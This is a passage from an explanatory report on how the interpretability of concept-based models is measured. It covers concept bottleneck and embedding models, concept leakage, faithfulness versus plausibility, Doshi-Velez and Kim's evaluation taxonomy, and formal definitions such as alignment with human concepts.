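# Measuring the interpretability of concept-based models: why no measure fits every task, and what the substitute metrics show

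## What does a concept-based model claim to explain?

A concept-based model is a machine-learning model that expresses its predictions through named properties that people can recognise, such as a bone spur in an x-ray or the wing colour of a bird. An ordinary neural network also computes intermediate numbers between input and answer, but those numbers have no names. Most tools for explaining such a network mark the pixels or words that weighed most in a prediction. The marks show a radiologist where the important evidence is in the image, but she has to guess what it is. A concept-based model predicts the concepts first and computes its answer from them, so she can read both.

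Researchers use the word "concept" loosely. *Concept-based Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a survey by Poeta, Ciravegna and colleagues (2025), sorts concepts into attributes that people define beforehand, clusters that a network forms during training, prototypes (training examples or pieces of them) and phrases from written descriptions of a class. Attributes and phrases come with names, but clusters and prototypes have none unless someone looks at them later and names them. The survey also separates tools for explaining a trained network from models with concepts built into a layer, and it calls these models transparent "at least to some extent". How transparent they are depends on the architecture, the training and exactly what passes from one part of the model to the next.

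### The encoder, the head and two standard tasks

The reference design is the concept bottleneck model (CBM). *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2020) revived it for modern neural networks from 2009 work on faces and animals. A CBM has two parts. The encoder $g$ turns the input $x$ into a score for each of $k$ concepts, $\hat{c} = g(x)$. The head $f$ computes the label from those scores alone, so the whole model is $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$. A developer can build a CBM by resizing one layer of an existing network to exactly $k$ units and adding a training penalty for each unit that departs from its annotated concept. The model needs the annotations only during training, and at test time it needs only the input.

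Two numbers describe how well such a model performs. Task accuracy is how often the final label is right, and concept accuracy is how often the predicted concepts match their annotations. (Where the label or the concepts are grades, researchers report the size of the error instead.)

Koh and colleagues worked with two tasks that the field has used ever since. The first uses 36,369 observations, each of one knee at one visit, from the Osteoarthritis Initiative (OAI), a study of people who have knee osteoarthritis or are at high risk of it. The label is a severity grade with four levels. The ten concepts are also grades. On the inner and outer sides of the knee, radiologists graded the narrowing of the joint space, as well as bone spurs and sclerosis (hardened bone) on the femur and the tibia. They graded spurs and sclerosis only in participants who had reached a threshold grade in at least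 one knee at some visit, and the researchers who prepared the data entered zero for everyone else. The head is a small three-layer network.

The other task is to identify which of 200 species a bird belongs to from a photograph. The dataset, CUB, has 11,788 pictures, and one crowdworker per picture recorded which of 312 attributes the bird had. Because these records are noisy, Koh and colleagues replaced them with a majority vote for each species. If more than half of the crows are labelled black-winged, every crow gets that label. They then kept the 112 attributes that at least ten species had after the vote. The head is a single linear layer, which adds up weighted scores for each species. Because the vote gives every picture of a species the same labels, a bird whose legs are out of view is still labelled with a leg colour. Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues (2026) compared the species-level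 labels with the original ones in *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* and found that they agreed on only about 82% of image–concept pairs.

### Training regimes, score types and interventions

There are three usual ways to train a CBM. In independent training, the encoder learns to predict the annotated concepts while the head learns to predict the label from the true concepts. The two meet only at test time, when the head has to work with predicted scores for the first time. In sequential training the encoder learns in the same way, and the head then learns from the encoder's predictions, errors included. Joint training fits both at once, by minimising

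$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big]$$

where $L_Y$ is the penalty for a wrong label, $L_{C_j}$ the penalty for a wrong value of concept $j$, and $\lambda$ the weight of the concepts. As $\lambda$ goes to zero the model turns into an ordinary network without concept supervision, and as it grows the result approaches sequential training. Koh and colleagues settled on $\lambda = 1$ for the knees and $0.01$ for the birds.

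Only joint training uses errors on the label to update the encoder. It can therefore shift a concept score in whatever direction makes the label easier to predict, as long as the concept penalty stays small.

The room for such shifts depends on the type of score. A hard score is 0 or 1, a soft score is a probability, and a logit score is an unbounded number that the sigmoid function would turn into a probability. With a hard score, the head learns only whether each concept is present or absent. With soft scores, 0.1 and 0.4 both mean "probably absent" to a human reader, yet the head can treat them quite differently. Some writers also use these terms to indicate how a model is trained. *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) uses "hard CBM" for a model with binary scores and independent training, while its soft and logit CBMs are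 jointly trained.

Koh and colleagues were most attracted to the concept intervention, in which a user replaces a predicted concept score with another value, usually the true one, and recomputes the label. A radiologist who realises that an apparent bone spur is an image artefact can set the bone spur score to zero and see whether the grade drops. The replacement value is obvious for hard and soft scores, but a logit has no natural "true" value. On the bird task, Koh and colleagues therefore set each logit to the 5th percentile of its training values for an absent concept and the 95th for a present one. They also changed related attributes together, assuming that a person looking at a wing reports its colour rather than answering yes or no for each possible colour.

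An intervention of this sort changes a number inside the model without changing anything in the patient. Suppose swelling accompanies arthritis but doesn't cause it. Correcting the swelling score may still improve the predicted grade, but that improvement wouldn't show that swelling causes arthritis.

### Concept embeddings and borrowed names

One number per concept is a narrow channel, and when the annotated concepts do not suffice for the task, accuracy suffers. Concept embedding models (CEMs), which Espinosa Zarlenga, Barbiero and colleagues (2022), in *Concept Embedding Models*, proposed as a remedy, widen it. For each concept $i$ the network computes two vectors from the input, $\hat{c}_i^+$ for "present" and $\hat{c}_i^-$ for "absent", and from the pair it computes a probability $\hat{p}_i$ that the concept is present. The head then receives the mixture

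$$\hat{c}_i = \hat{p}_i\, \hat{c}_i^+ + (1 - \hat{p}_i)\, \hat{c}_i^-$$

for every concept, joined end to end. To intervene, the user sets $\hat{p}_i$ to 1 or 0, so that if the model had put a present concept at 0.1, the head now gets the pure "present" vector in place of a mixture that was nine-tenths "absent". During training, random interventions of the same kind accustom the head to such switches.

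A CEM offers its user the list of probabilities as an explanation, but the head works from the vectors. Because the network computes both vectors for each concept afresh from each input, the head can receive different vectors for two pictures with identical probabilities. Even a user who corrects every concept only selects which vector goes forward and cannot change its contents.

Another group of models does without human annotation. *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models* (Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method, which is to freeze an already trained network, learn a light projection from its internal activations to concept scores, and put a simple classifier on top. The concept labels for the projection come either from a separate annotated dataset or from a vision-language model, which judges how well an image fits a phrase.

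*Label-Free Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Oikarinen, Das and colleagues (2023), automates both the choice of concepts and the labelling of images. The language model GPT-3 lists the features important for recognising each class, the things commonly seen around it, and the broader categories to which it belongs. Filters then delete phrases longer than 30 characters, phrases too close to the name of a class (which would make the explanation circular), near-duplicates, and phrases that fit few of the training images. The vision-language model CLIP scores every training image against each remaining phrase, and each unit is trained so that its activation across the images follows CLIP's scores for one phrase. Units that match those scores too poorly are removed. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, by Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026), takes a similar approach to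 sorting news articles, using Claude 4.5 Sonnet to name the concepts, CLIP to score the pictures, and a sentence-embedding model to score the text.

No person has checked the images in this process to confirm that the concept is there. A unit's name means that the unit tracks another model's response to a phrase, and whether that response tracks what the phrase names remains open. Schmalwasser and colleagues describe two ways this can fail. A concept may look different in the separate dataset than in the task at hand, or the labelling model may make systematic errors, such as always reporting "sky" and "clouds" together. Random errors do less harm because they can cancel out.

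### Faithful and plausible explanations

All these models produce explanations that read well, such as "the knee has severe arthritis because the joint space is narrow and there are spurs on the femur." But an explanation can sound like a doctor's without reporting what the model computed. The standard terms for this distinction are plausibility and faithfulness. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the process that led to the prediction.

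An explanation can be useful or convincing without showing how a model reached its answer. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights words in a text as the grounds for its answer. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. People will do better with the highlights than without them, because they learn to distrust answers that seem to be based on punctuation, but none of the highlights show the system's actual grounds. Jacovi and Goldberg's worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and believes the explanation gives the model's actual grounds.

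Advocates of concept-based models often answer that their models are interpretable by design, so the gap cannot arise. Before CBMs became popular, Jacovi and Goldberg had already argued that a claim that a model is "inherently interpretable" still has to be verified. Their example was the attention mechanism in language models, which many researchers thought revealed the model's reasons until others cast doubt on this. They also called strict faithfulness a "unicorn" and proposed judging faithfulness by degree, so that one could call an explanation faithful enough for a given model, task or region of inputs.

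They advise against using human labels to test faithfulness, because such labels record what a model ought to find rather than what it used. This advice is difficult to apply to concept-based models, since concept accuracy is measured against human labels. Such a comparison seems hard to avoid entirely, because "bone spur" gets its meaning from the people who use the phrase. Still, a good match shows only that the score agrees with the word, not how the encoder produced the score.

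### Detection, meaning and use

Anyone who calls a concept explanation faithful makes three claims about the model. In the knee example, the explanation is that the grade is severe because of spurs on the femur.

- Detection: the model detected the concept from the concept's own evidence. The score for spurs is high because of the spurs, and not because the whole joint looks worn or the image resembles others from severe cases.
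- Meaning: the score carries what its name says and no more. Information that helps to predict the grade or the other concepts, but is not part of "spur", has not slipped into it. Researchers call such hidden information leakage.
- Use: the model computed the grade from the scores, in the way that the explanation shows.

Papers divide the problem in slightly different ways. Moreau and colleagues require a model to detect concepts accurately and its scores to encode only their intended meaning. However, they measure detection by how closely the scores fit the concept labels, which is a weaker requirement than detecting concepts from the right evidence. Saralajew and colleagues distinguish predicted labels that rest on information the concepts do not express from concept scores that rest on the wrong part of the image. The first case includes failures of both meaning and use, because the extra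 information can reach the predicted label through the concept scores or bypass them.

Each assertion can fail while the others hold, so it is useful to keep them separate. CUB's concept labels are set at the species level, and as Saralajew and colleagues observe, a model that recognises the species can look up all its attributes and reach 100% concept accuracy without examining a beak or a wing. The claim that such a model detects the concepts would be false even if its concept scores were hard and its head were a plain weighted sum.

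The bottleneck itself supports only the claim about how the model uses its concept scores, and it supports that claim only in part. Since $\hat{y} = f(g(x))$, two inputs with the same scores must get the same label, and editing a score shows exactly what the head does with the edited value. An ordinary network offers no comparable guarantee, but the guarantee does not make the head readable. On the bird task the head is linear, so a user can list each attribute's contribution to a species, though 112 attributes and 200 species give 22,400 weights to consult. Oikarinen and colleagues prune theirs to between 25 and 35 per class for this reason. The knee model's three-layer head does not allow such a list. A radiologist can try different combinations of findings, but even if each of the ten concepts had only two values there would be 1,024 combinations, and what she learns from one may not apply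 to the next.

A side channel removes even the partial guarantee, because the label no longer depends on the concept scores alone. Side channels are direct routes from the input to the label, or extra unnamed units next to the concepts, which some designers add to make up for concepts that nobody annotated. The motive is sound, as in Parisini and colleagues' example of a cancer model whose concepts describe a local biopsy while the right treatment depends on whether the cancer has spread elsewhere. But as Koh and colleagues noted, a user cannot cleanly change one concept, because the direct route may carry information about that same concept. An openly declared side channel is still arguably better than a strict bottleneck that pushes the missing information into scores labelled "tumour grade", because the user at least knows that the side channel is there.

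CEMs have no declared side channel, but their vectors can act as one. Saralajew and colleagues trained a simple linear classifier to predict the species from a CEM's displayed concept scores alone. Its accuracy was 7 percentage points below the CEM's with species-level labels and 15 points below with per-image labels. A classifier of the same kind that received the vectors came within about two points of the CEM in both settings, so the vectors contain the missing information, which the user does not see. The 7-point gap calls for some caution, because an ordinary CBM, whose head receives only the scores, also showed a gap of nearly 4 points with species-level labels.

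### A model that is right about everything until somebody corrects it

In an example constructed for this report, two concepts, $c_1$ and $c_2$, are independent, and each is present half of the time. The label, $y = c_1 \text{ OR } c_2$, is 1 if at least one concept is present. The encoder's score for $c_2$ is exact. Its score for $c_1$ is 0.9 when $c_1$ is present. When $c_1$ is absent, the score is 0.4 if $c_2$ is present and 0.1 if it is not. The head uses only the score for $c_1$ and outputs 1 when that score exceeds 0.25.

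| $c_1$ | $c_2$ | True label | Score for $c_1$ | Model's label | Label after both concepts get their true values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0 (wrong) |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

With the usual threshold of 0.5, the scores 0.1 and 0.4 count as "absent" and 0.9 as "present", so concept accuracy is 100%. Task accuracy is also 100%. When both concepts are absent, the score of 0.1 is below the head's cut-off of 0.25, so the answer is 0. The score is 0.4 when only $c_2$ is present and 0.9 in the two cases with $c_1$ present. Both scores are above the cut-off, so the answer is 1.

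A user now replaces every concept score with its true value. When both concepts are absent, the first score becomes 0 and the answer stays 0. When $c_1$ is present, the first score becomes 1 and the answer stays 1, whether or not $c_2$ is present. But when only $c_2$ is present, the first score drops from 0.4 to 0, below the cut-off, and the answer changes from right to wrong. The four cases are equally common, so task accuracy falls to 75%. The user has corrected no mistakes, because every score was already correct at the threshold of 0.5. The intervention only removed the difference between 0.1 and 0.4, which the model used to encode $c_2$. Rounding the scores to 0 and 1 before they reach the head would have the same effect.

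The failure is in the meaning of the score named $c_1$, which also carries information about $c_2$. The bottleneck is intact, and the head is about as simple as possible. But when only $c_2$ is present, a display of rounded concepts would read "$c_1$ absent, $c_2$ present, therefore 1". This correctly states the OR rule but misdescribes the model, in which the score for $c_2$ has no effect on the output. The task doesn't require this behavior, since a head that added the two true values and answered 1 for any sum above zero would always be right.

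The numbers are invented, but Parisini and colleagues found the same pattern in CBMs trained on a synthetic task with the same OR rule. In a jointly trained soft model with $\lambda = 1$, the scores for the first concept split into groups according to the values of the other concept and the label. With $\lambda = 0.01$, the distribution of the scores looked more like the label's than the concept's. At a threshold of 0.5, the model with $\lambda = 1$ had essentially the same concept accuracy as a hard model with no leakage.

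## Why is there no accepted measure of interpretability that fits every task?

The OR model scores 100% on both task accuracy and concept accuracy, yet a display of its rounded concepts misdescribes how it works. Neither score therefore measures interpretability, and researchers have not agreed on another measure that fits every task. The standard explanation is in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, by Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017). *XALIGN* (2026), which presents a visual tool for inspecting AI explanations, still builds on their taxonomy of evaluation and repeats their complaint that the field lacks an agreed definition.

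In 2017, Doshi-Velez and Kim saw researchers judging interpretability in two ways. Some tried a system out in an application, or a simplified version of one, and considered it interpretable if it was useful there. Others declared a whole class of models interpretable, such as rule lists or sparse linear models (weighted sums in which most weights are zero), and then looked for the best model in that class. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought both approaches were reasonable up to a point, since people are the right judges of what people can understand.

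But neither way allows comparisons between classes of models. Suppose one bird classifier decides from five attributes, and another compares the picture with five stored photographs. The first is sparse in features and the second in prototypes, but a photograph can hold far more information than an attribute. Doshi-Velez and Kim asked how to compare two such models. This is a practical question for concept-based models, because Poeta and colleagues count both attributes and prototypes as concepts in their survey.

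### Explanation as a response to an incomplete problem

Their argument runs in four steps, though they leave the last one mostly implicit:

1. Interpretability is "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human".
2. People need explanations when the formal statement of a problem leaves out something they care about.
3. What it leaves out differs from task to task, and so do the time and expertise of the person who reads the explanation.
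4. An explanation that serves one task may therefore fail another, and nobody can say how good it is without naming the task.

The definition in the first step comes almost straight from a dictionary. It involves a human being and relies on the word "explain", which, as they admit, has no formal definition.

"Towards a Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning" argues that many systems, such as postcode sorters and aircraft collision avoidance systems, need no explanation, either because mistakes have minor consequences or because engineers have studied and tested the problem enough to trust the result. Explanation becomes necessary when the problem is incomplete, meaning that its designers could not write down everything that matters. Incompleteness is different from uncertainty. A tracking system's estimate of a missile's position may be uncertain, but the system can calculate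 how far off the estimate is likely to be. Incompleteness introduces a bias that nobody has quantified. Suppose a hospital wants to know which patients would benefit from knee surgery, but trains its model to predict severity grades because those are what it has on file. Even if the model assigns an accurate probability to every grade, the hospital cannot tell from those probabilities that it is predicting the wrong thing.

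Doshi-Velez and Kim list five situations of this kind:

- Scientific understanding: the user wants knowledge, and nobody can state in full what would count as knowledge.
- Safety: nobody can test a complex system in every situation in which it might fail.
- Ethics: the user's idea of fairness may be too abstract to encode, or the system may discriminate in a way that nobody anticipated.
- Mismatched objectives: the system optimises a stand-in for the real goal, such as cholesterol control without regard to whether patients will keep taking the drug.
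- Trade-offs between objectives: two goals such as privacy and prediction quality compete, and nobody knows exactly how much of one buys how much of the other.

Lipton (2016) had reached much the same view a year earlier in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*. The usual performance metrics are computed from only predictions and true labels, so anyone who also demands an interpretation must want something those metrics miss. One of his examples is a model that predicted a lower risk of death from pneumonia for patients with asthma than for others. The pattern in the data was real, because hospitals had treated asthma patients more aggressively. A hospital that used the model to decide who needed urgent care would have withdrawn the treatment that kept those patients alive. Test accuracy on past patients does not reveal this problem, but a doctor who sees that the model links asthma to lower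 risk can spot it immediately.

Once researchers can say exactly what the formal problem left out, they can often measure it directly and skip the explanation. Doshi-Velez and Kim note that this happened in parts of fairness and privacy research, which flourished after people formalised the criteria. Explanations are for whatever remains unformalised, so a general score for how well they cover it is hard to define, because it would need a description of what remains. Narrower scores are still possible. For example, an experimenter can plant a known defect in a model and count how many users find it, but the result applies to that type of defect and may not predict how well users would find other types.

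People need different explanations for different tasks. A scientist may want to know the general patterns in a model, while a rejected loan applicant wants the reason for one decision. The time available also varies, since a nurse at a bedside has a minute or two and a scientist may have days. Expertise changes what counts as a single item of information. A clinician can group autism and ADHD as developmental conditions, while a layperson has to remember two unrelated terms. Doshi-Velez and Kim add that experts may prefer a somewhat larger model that confirms facts they know over a smaller, more opaque one.

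The knee model from the Koh study, for example, may serve a radiologist who wants to check the findings for one patient but fail an auditor who wants to know how it treats every combination of findings. Any score computed from the model without considering who is using it would be the same for both.

### When can a proxy stand in for people?

Doshi-Velez and Kim's remedy was to sort evaluations by how close they come to real use. In application-grounded evaluation, real users do the real task, or a shortened version of it. If a model is supposed to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors diagnose patients and the experimenter records whether they make better decisions. The proper baseline is how much explanations written by other people help with the same task. Such studies are slow and expensive.

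Human-grounded evaluation tests people on a simplified task, so that laypeople can take part. Doshi-Velez and Kim describe three designs. In a forced choice, participants see two explanations and pick the better one. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output and say what would have to change for the model to give a different one.

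Forced choice mainly measures how convincing an explanation is, which Jacovi and Goldberg would call its plausibility. The two simulation designs come closer to measuring faithfulness, but a misleading explanation can still pass the forward-simulation test. For example, a participant who sees the OR model's rounded concepts and the OR rule will predict all four labels correctly.

The result of a counterfactual test on the same model depends on how the experimenter removes a concept. Suppose only $c_2$ is present and the model answers 1. Asked what would change the answer to 0, the participant says removing $c_2$. If the experimenter removes $c_2$ from the input, the score for $c_1$ drops from 0.4 to 0.1 and the answer becomes 0, so the participant seems to have understood the model. If the experimenter instead sets the score for $c_2$ to 0 without changing the score for $c_1$, the test reveals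 the fault, because the answer stays at 1 when the head never uses the score for $c_2$.

Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a computed proxy for interpretability, such as the number of non-zero weights, and involves no human subjects. Any score that a program can compute from a concept-based model belongs in this category, including task accuracy and concept accuracy when researchers offer them as evidence of interpretability.

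Doshi-Velez and Kim's taxonomy comes with a condition that researchers can easily overlook. They consider a proxy most appropriate once someone has validated the model class or the regulariser, for instance in experiments with people. (A regulariser is a training penalty that pushes a model towards some property, such as fewer non-zero weights.) They also allow proxies when a method is still immature or when experiments on people would be unethical. Otherwise, a researcher may report that a new method yields sparser models only if someone has already shown that sparsity is the right goal. They also ask that the evaluation match the claim. A paper about optimising a model class can rely on proxies, but a paper that claims to help doctors needs an evaluation with doctors, or at least with people doing a closely related task.

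Even size, the most familiar proxy, met this condition poorly. *On Cognitive Preferences and the Plausibility of Rule-based Models* (2018) reviewed the evidence on whether smaller models are more interpretable and called it "limited and conflicting". Some studies found that people handled smaller models better, but Allahyari and Lavesson found in 2011 that people could judge larger ones more interpretable. According to the review, the results conflict because the studies measured different things. Most of those favouring small models tested whether people could parse the model, whereas Allahyari and Lavesson's participants also drew on what they already knew about the subject.

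Researchers still propose new proxies. *Clarity* (2026) offers a "unified metric" for CBMs that combines sparsity, concept precision and task accuracy. A higher score means that a model does better on some mix of the three. It would take an experiment to show that people also find higher-scoring models easier to understand.

### The matrix of tasks and methods

Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed mapping how usefulness varies in a large table, with a row for each real-world task and a column for each method. Each cell would record how well the method worked on the task, such as how much a decision tree less than four levels deep helped doctors identify pneumonia patients under 30 in the United States.

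Statistical methods could then look for a small number of hidden factors behind the many cells. In symbols, if $M_{tm}$ is the performance of method $m$ on task $t$, one looks for numbers such that

$$M_{tm} \approx \sum_{k} u_{tk}\, v_{mk}$$

where $u_{tk}$ is how much task $t$ requires property $k$, and $v_{mk}$ is how much of that property method $m$ has. Recommendation systems use the same technique to predict which films a viewer will like from a few underlying tastes. With the factors in hand, a developer facing a new task could predict which methods are worth trying.

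They guessed what the factors would be. On the task side, they listed the scope of the explanation (general patterns or one decision), where the incompleteness lies and how severe it is, the time available, and the user's expertise. On the method side, they listed the type of basic unit in an explanation, which they call a cognitive chunk and which might be a raw feature, a meaningful derived feature or a prototype. They also listed the number of chunks, how the chunks are organised and combined, and how the explanation handles uncertainty. In a CBM, the chunks are the named concepts, and the head determines how they combine.

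Nobody appears to have built the full matrix. The researchers who proposed it expected it to be expensive, since every cell requires an evaluation in a real application, and they called for repositories of problems with domain experts available to judge the results. Later papers supply parts of the matrix or take a different approach. *Explanation from Specification* (2020) proposes identifying the factors for each case as a separate step before anyone designs an algorithm. In *Connecting Algorithmic Research and Usage Contexts*, Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2022) made a grid of criteria, such as faithfulness, stability and compactness, against typical uses, such as debugging a model. They filled it in by asking experts and crowdworkers how important each criterion was for each use, so it records opinions about usefulness rather than measurements. Even labeling the matrix's columns is hard,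 because papers use the same word for different quantities and different words for the same one, as Subhash, Chen and colleagues (2022) found in *What Makes a Good Explanation?*

*A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning* (Nofshin, Brown and colleagues, 2024) comes closest to filling in part of the matrix. The team, which included Doshi-Velez, compared four kinds of explanation on three tasks. Each explanation was a list of weights showing how much each input feature mattered. One kind was as faithful as possible, another was sparse, a third was robust (it changed little between similar inputs), and the last was both sparse and robust. The tasks were forward simulation, a version of counterfactual simulation in which participants said which way the output would move, and a check on whether the model had used a forbidden feature. The team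 first ran simulations with very small decision trees in place of users, and used the results to predict 17 differences between the explanations. They then tested these predictions on 156 people, who answered questions about the health of imaginary aliens.

Different explanations worked best on different tasks. Faithful ones were best for detecting a forbidden feature, because a sparse list may omit a feature with a small but real influence. Robust ones were best for the counterfactual questions, though this was clear only among the better-performing participants. Of the 17 predicted differences, 7 held when all participants were included and 13 held when only the better half of each group was. The second figure deserves some caution, because each group had about ten members and the team chose the better half using the same scores it then compared. No result clearly went in the opposite direction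 to the prediction.

### Does dependence on the task rule out a general measure?

If the best explanation changes with the task, no single number can rank explanations correctly for all tasks. Some facts about interpretability may still be independent of the task. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two properties matter, how well a method shows overall patterns and how well it shows the reasons for a single case. For an audit, the first property has a weight of 2 and the second a weight of 1, and these weights are reversed for a decision about one patient.

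| Method | Shows overall patterns | Shows reasons for one case | Value for the audit | Value for the patient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 | 7 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |

Method A is better for the audit and B for the patient, so neither is more interpretable in general. Each method's two property scores stay the same across tasks, and only the weights on those scores change. Method C is no better than A or B on either property, and it would not be the best choice for any task where both properties matter. A single ranking would exist only if one factor explained the whole matrix. With a few factors, researchers would need to report a short profile instead of one score, but the profile would still be useful for untested tasks.

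Doshi-Velez and Kim hoped for roughly that, and some evidence supports them. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019), which they both co-wrote, tested people on sets of if-then rules, varying the length of the rules, the number of newly defined concepts and the repetition of terms. Participants answered three kinds of question, about either recipes or medicines for aliens. Each new concept added about six seconds to the time for a correct answer in both domains. Each additional line added about one second, and repetition made no reliable difference. Of the 21 effects that were statistically significant in at least one domain, 19 had the same direction in both, and the other two were inconclusive in one domain. The pattern also held across the three kinds of question.

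The evidence is narrow. The researchers wrote all the rules by hand, the three kinds of question required participants to work through the same sort of rules, and the variations affected speed without any clear effect on accuracy. The result is still compatible with that of Nofshin and colleagues. Lage and colleagues made explanations longer or more complicated while the rules still fully described the hypothetical system, and the extra complexity tended to slow people down on every task. Nofshin and colleagues chose functions that no explanation could describe in a sparse, faithful and robust way, so every explanation had to sacrifice at least one of these properties. Which one people could best do without depended on the task. Nofshin and colleagues point out that for a simple enough function, the sparsest explanation is also the most faithful and the most robust.

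Faithfulness is the component of interpretability that most plausibly doesn't depend on the task. In *Interpretable machine learning*, Murdoch, Singh and colleagues (2019) distinguish predictive accuracy (how well the model fits the data), descriptive accuracy (how well an interpretation captures what the model has learned) and relevancy (whether the interpretation gives a particular audience insight into a chosen problem). They write that in genomics, a patient, a doctor, a biologist and a statistician may want different interpretations of one model, but that these should be consistent with each other. Relevancy therefore depends on the reader, but if the OR model's display implies that the score for $c_2$ determined the answer, that is false no matter who reads it.

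For concept-based models, this means that researchers can check detection, meaning and use without first choosing an audience, because these are claims about the model. A good result would still not be enough to make the model interpretable. For example, the full list of weights in the bird model's head is perfectly accurate, but few people would learn much from reading it.

Even descriptive accuracy requires a choice, however. One of the functions in the study by Nofshin and colleagues rises overall but has small ripples, so it slopes downwards at some points. An explanation that is faithful close to such a point gives the downward slope, while a robust one gives the upward trend. Both are correct, the first for small changes to the input and the second for large ones. The study's formula for faithfulness averages the error over inputs near the point of interest, and researchers have to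 decide how near. The OR model requires a similar choice, because the OR rule predicts its label perfectly on every input that occurs but fails when a user edits the scores. That might be acceptable to a user who only reads the display, but not to one who intends to correct concepts. The size of the error is a matter of fact once researchers have fixed the range of inputs and edits, but the right range depends partly on the intended use.

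Lipton raises a separate doubt, that "interpretability" covers several ideas and a model can satisfy one but not another, whatever the task. He divides transparency into three kinds. A model is simulatable if a person can work through its whole calculation in reasonable time, decomposable if each part has an intuitive meaning, and algorithmically transparent if we understand how the training procedure behaves. In a CBM that classifies birds with a linear head, the head is decomposable because every weight connects a named attribute to a species. But few people could simulate the head for all 200 species, and the deep encoder beneath it is neither simulatable nor algorithmically transparent.

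Decomposability is also less reliable than it seems. Lipton observes that in a linear model of flu risk, the weight for vaccination can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity. The weights in a concept head can also shift this way when a developer adds or drops a concept. Lipton concludes that a claim of interpretability is meaningful only with a specific definition. He also denies that linear models or decision trees are inherently interpretable, since a deep enough tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network.

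Research on concept-based models often specifies neither the definition of interpretability nor the task. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 123 papers published since 2020 and examined the ten most common datasets. In five of them, correcting a concept has no clear practical purpose. One of the five is the bird dataset, which 72 of the papers use, while 6 use the knee x-rays. A result on birds would be hard to assign to a row of Doshi-Velez and Kim's matrix, because nobody has said what the person looking at the wing colour is trying to decide.

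## Could a formal definition supply the missing measure?

Doshi-Velez and Kim's definition of interpretability is informal, so nobody can calculate anything from it. Other informal definitions have the same weakness. *Shedding Light on Black Box Machine Learning Algorithms* (2018), for instance, adopts Miller's definition, under which one model is more interpretable than another if its decisions are easier to understand. This definition includes no procedure for comparing models and leaves open who has to find the decisions easier to understand.

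Several groups have since proposed formal definitions of interpretability that name no particular task, and they make a serious case. A single definition could include the user as a variable, just as "fits" means the same thing for every shoe even though whether a shoe fits depends on the foot. Once the user is specified, researchers can calculate whether a given model meets the definition.

### Tracing an answer to its concepts

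The simplest proposed definition leaves nothing to fill in. Parisini and colleagues call a CBM interpretable in the sense that its output can be "deterministically and uniquely traced" to how strongly it activates semantically meaningful concepts. They assume that the annotated concepts are appropriate and that the model has learned them properly.

Almost every CBM passes the first half of this test, because the same scores always produce the same label. Even the OR model passes, since its answer of 1 traces back to a score of 0.4 for $c_1$. The words "semantically meaningful" are harder to satisfy. A reader cannot tell from the 0.4 how far $c_1$ is present, because the score signals $c_2$. Parisini and colleagues treat such leakage as a breach of the definition, and they argue that CEMs favour accuracy over interpretability. But the definition gives only a yes or a no, and the yes depends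 on an assumption that somebody has to check. To measure how interpretable a model is, they use their leakage scores and the model's performance when users correct its concepts, which they call "the only robust indicator of interpretability in a CBM".

The definition could therefore put a bird classifier and a knee model in the same class, but it could not rank them within that class. A trace can also be unique without making sense to anyone. A radiologist can see all ten of the knee model's scores and still not know why the model's head turns them into a particular grade.

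### Alignment with a person's concepts

Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2023), in *Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder*, try to define what makes a concept score meaningful. They argue that the score has to mean what the concept's name means to a particular person. The word "intraepithelial", for example, may be essential in an explanation for a doctor but gibberish to her patient. They take that person's vocabulary $H$ as given and treat its concepts as understandable by definition.

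They then imagine a game. The person has a knob for each of her concepts and a display of the model's scores. Turning the "bone spur" knob changes the spurs in the x-ray, and she watches which score moves. If she can work out which score belongs to which knob, she can safely give the score the knob's name. Formally, the model's scores are aligned with her concepts if each displayed score $M_j$ has the form

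$$M_j = \mu_j\big(H_{\pi(j)},\, N_j\big)$$

where $\pi(j)$ picks out the one human concept that goes with score $j$, and $N_j$ is independent noise. Two conditions apply:

- D1: as long as $H_{\pi(j)}$ stays the same, $M_j$ does not change, whatever happens to the other concepts.
- D2: as $H_{\pi(j)}$ increases, the average value of $M_j$ always rises or always falls.

D1 is equivalent to what researchers call disentanglement. It would allow a spur score that is high for grades 0 and 2 and low for grades 1 and 3. Such a score depends only on spurs but would confuse anyone trying to adjust it, and D2 rules it out.

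The OR model satisfies D2 because the average score for $c_1$ is 0.25 when $c_1$ is absent and 0.9 when it is present. It fails D1 because, when $c_1$ is absent, turning on $c_2$ raises the score for $c_1$ from 0.1 to 0.4. Checking alignment reveals a fault that does not show up in the model's 100% concept accuracy. Marconato and colleagues prove more generally that aligned scores have no leakage.

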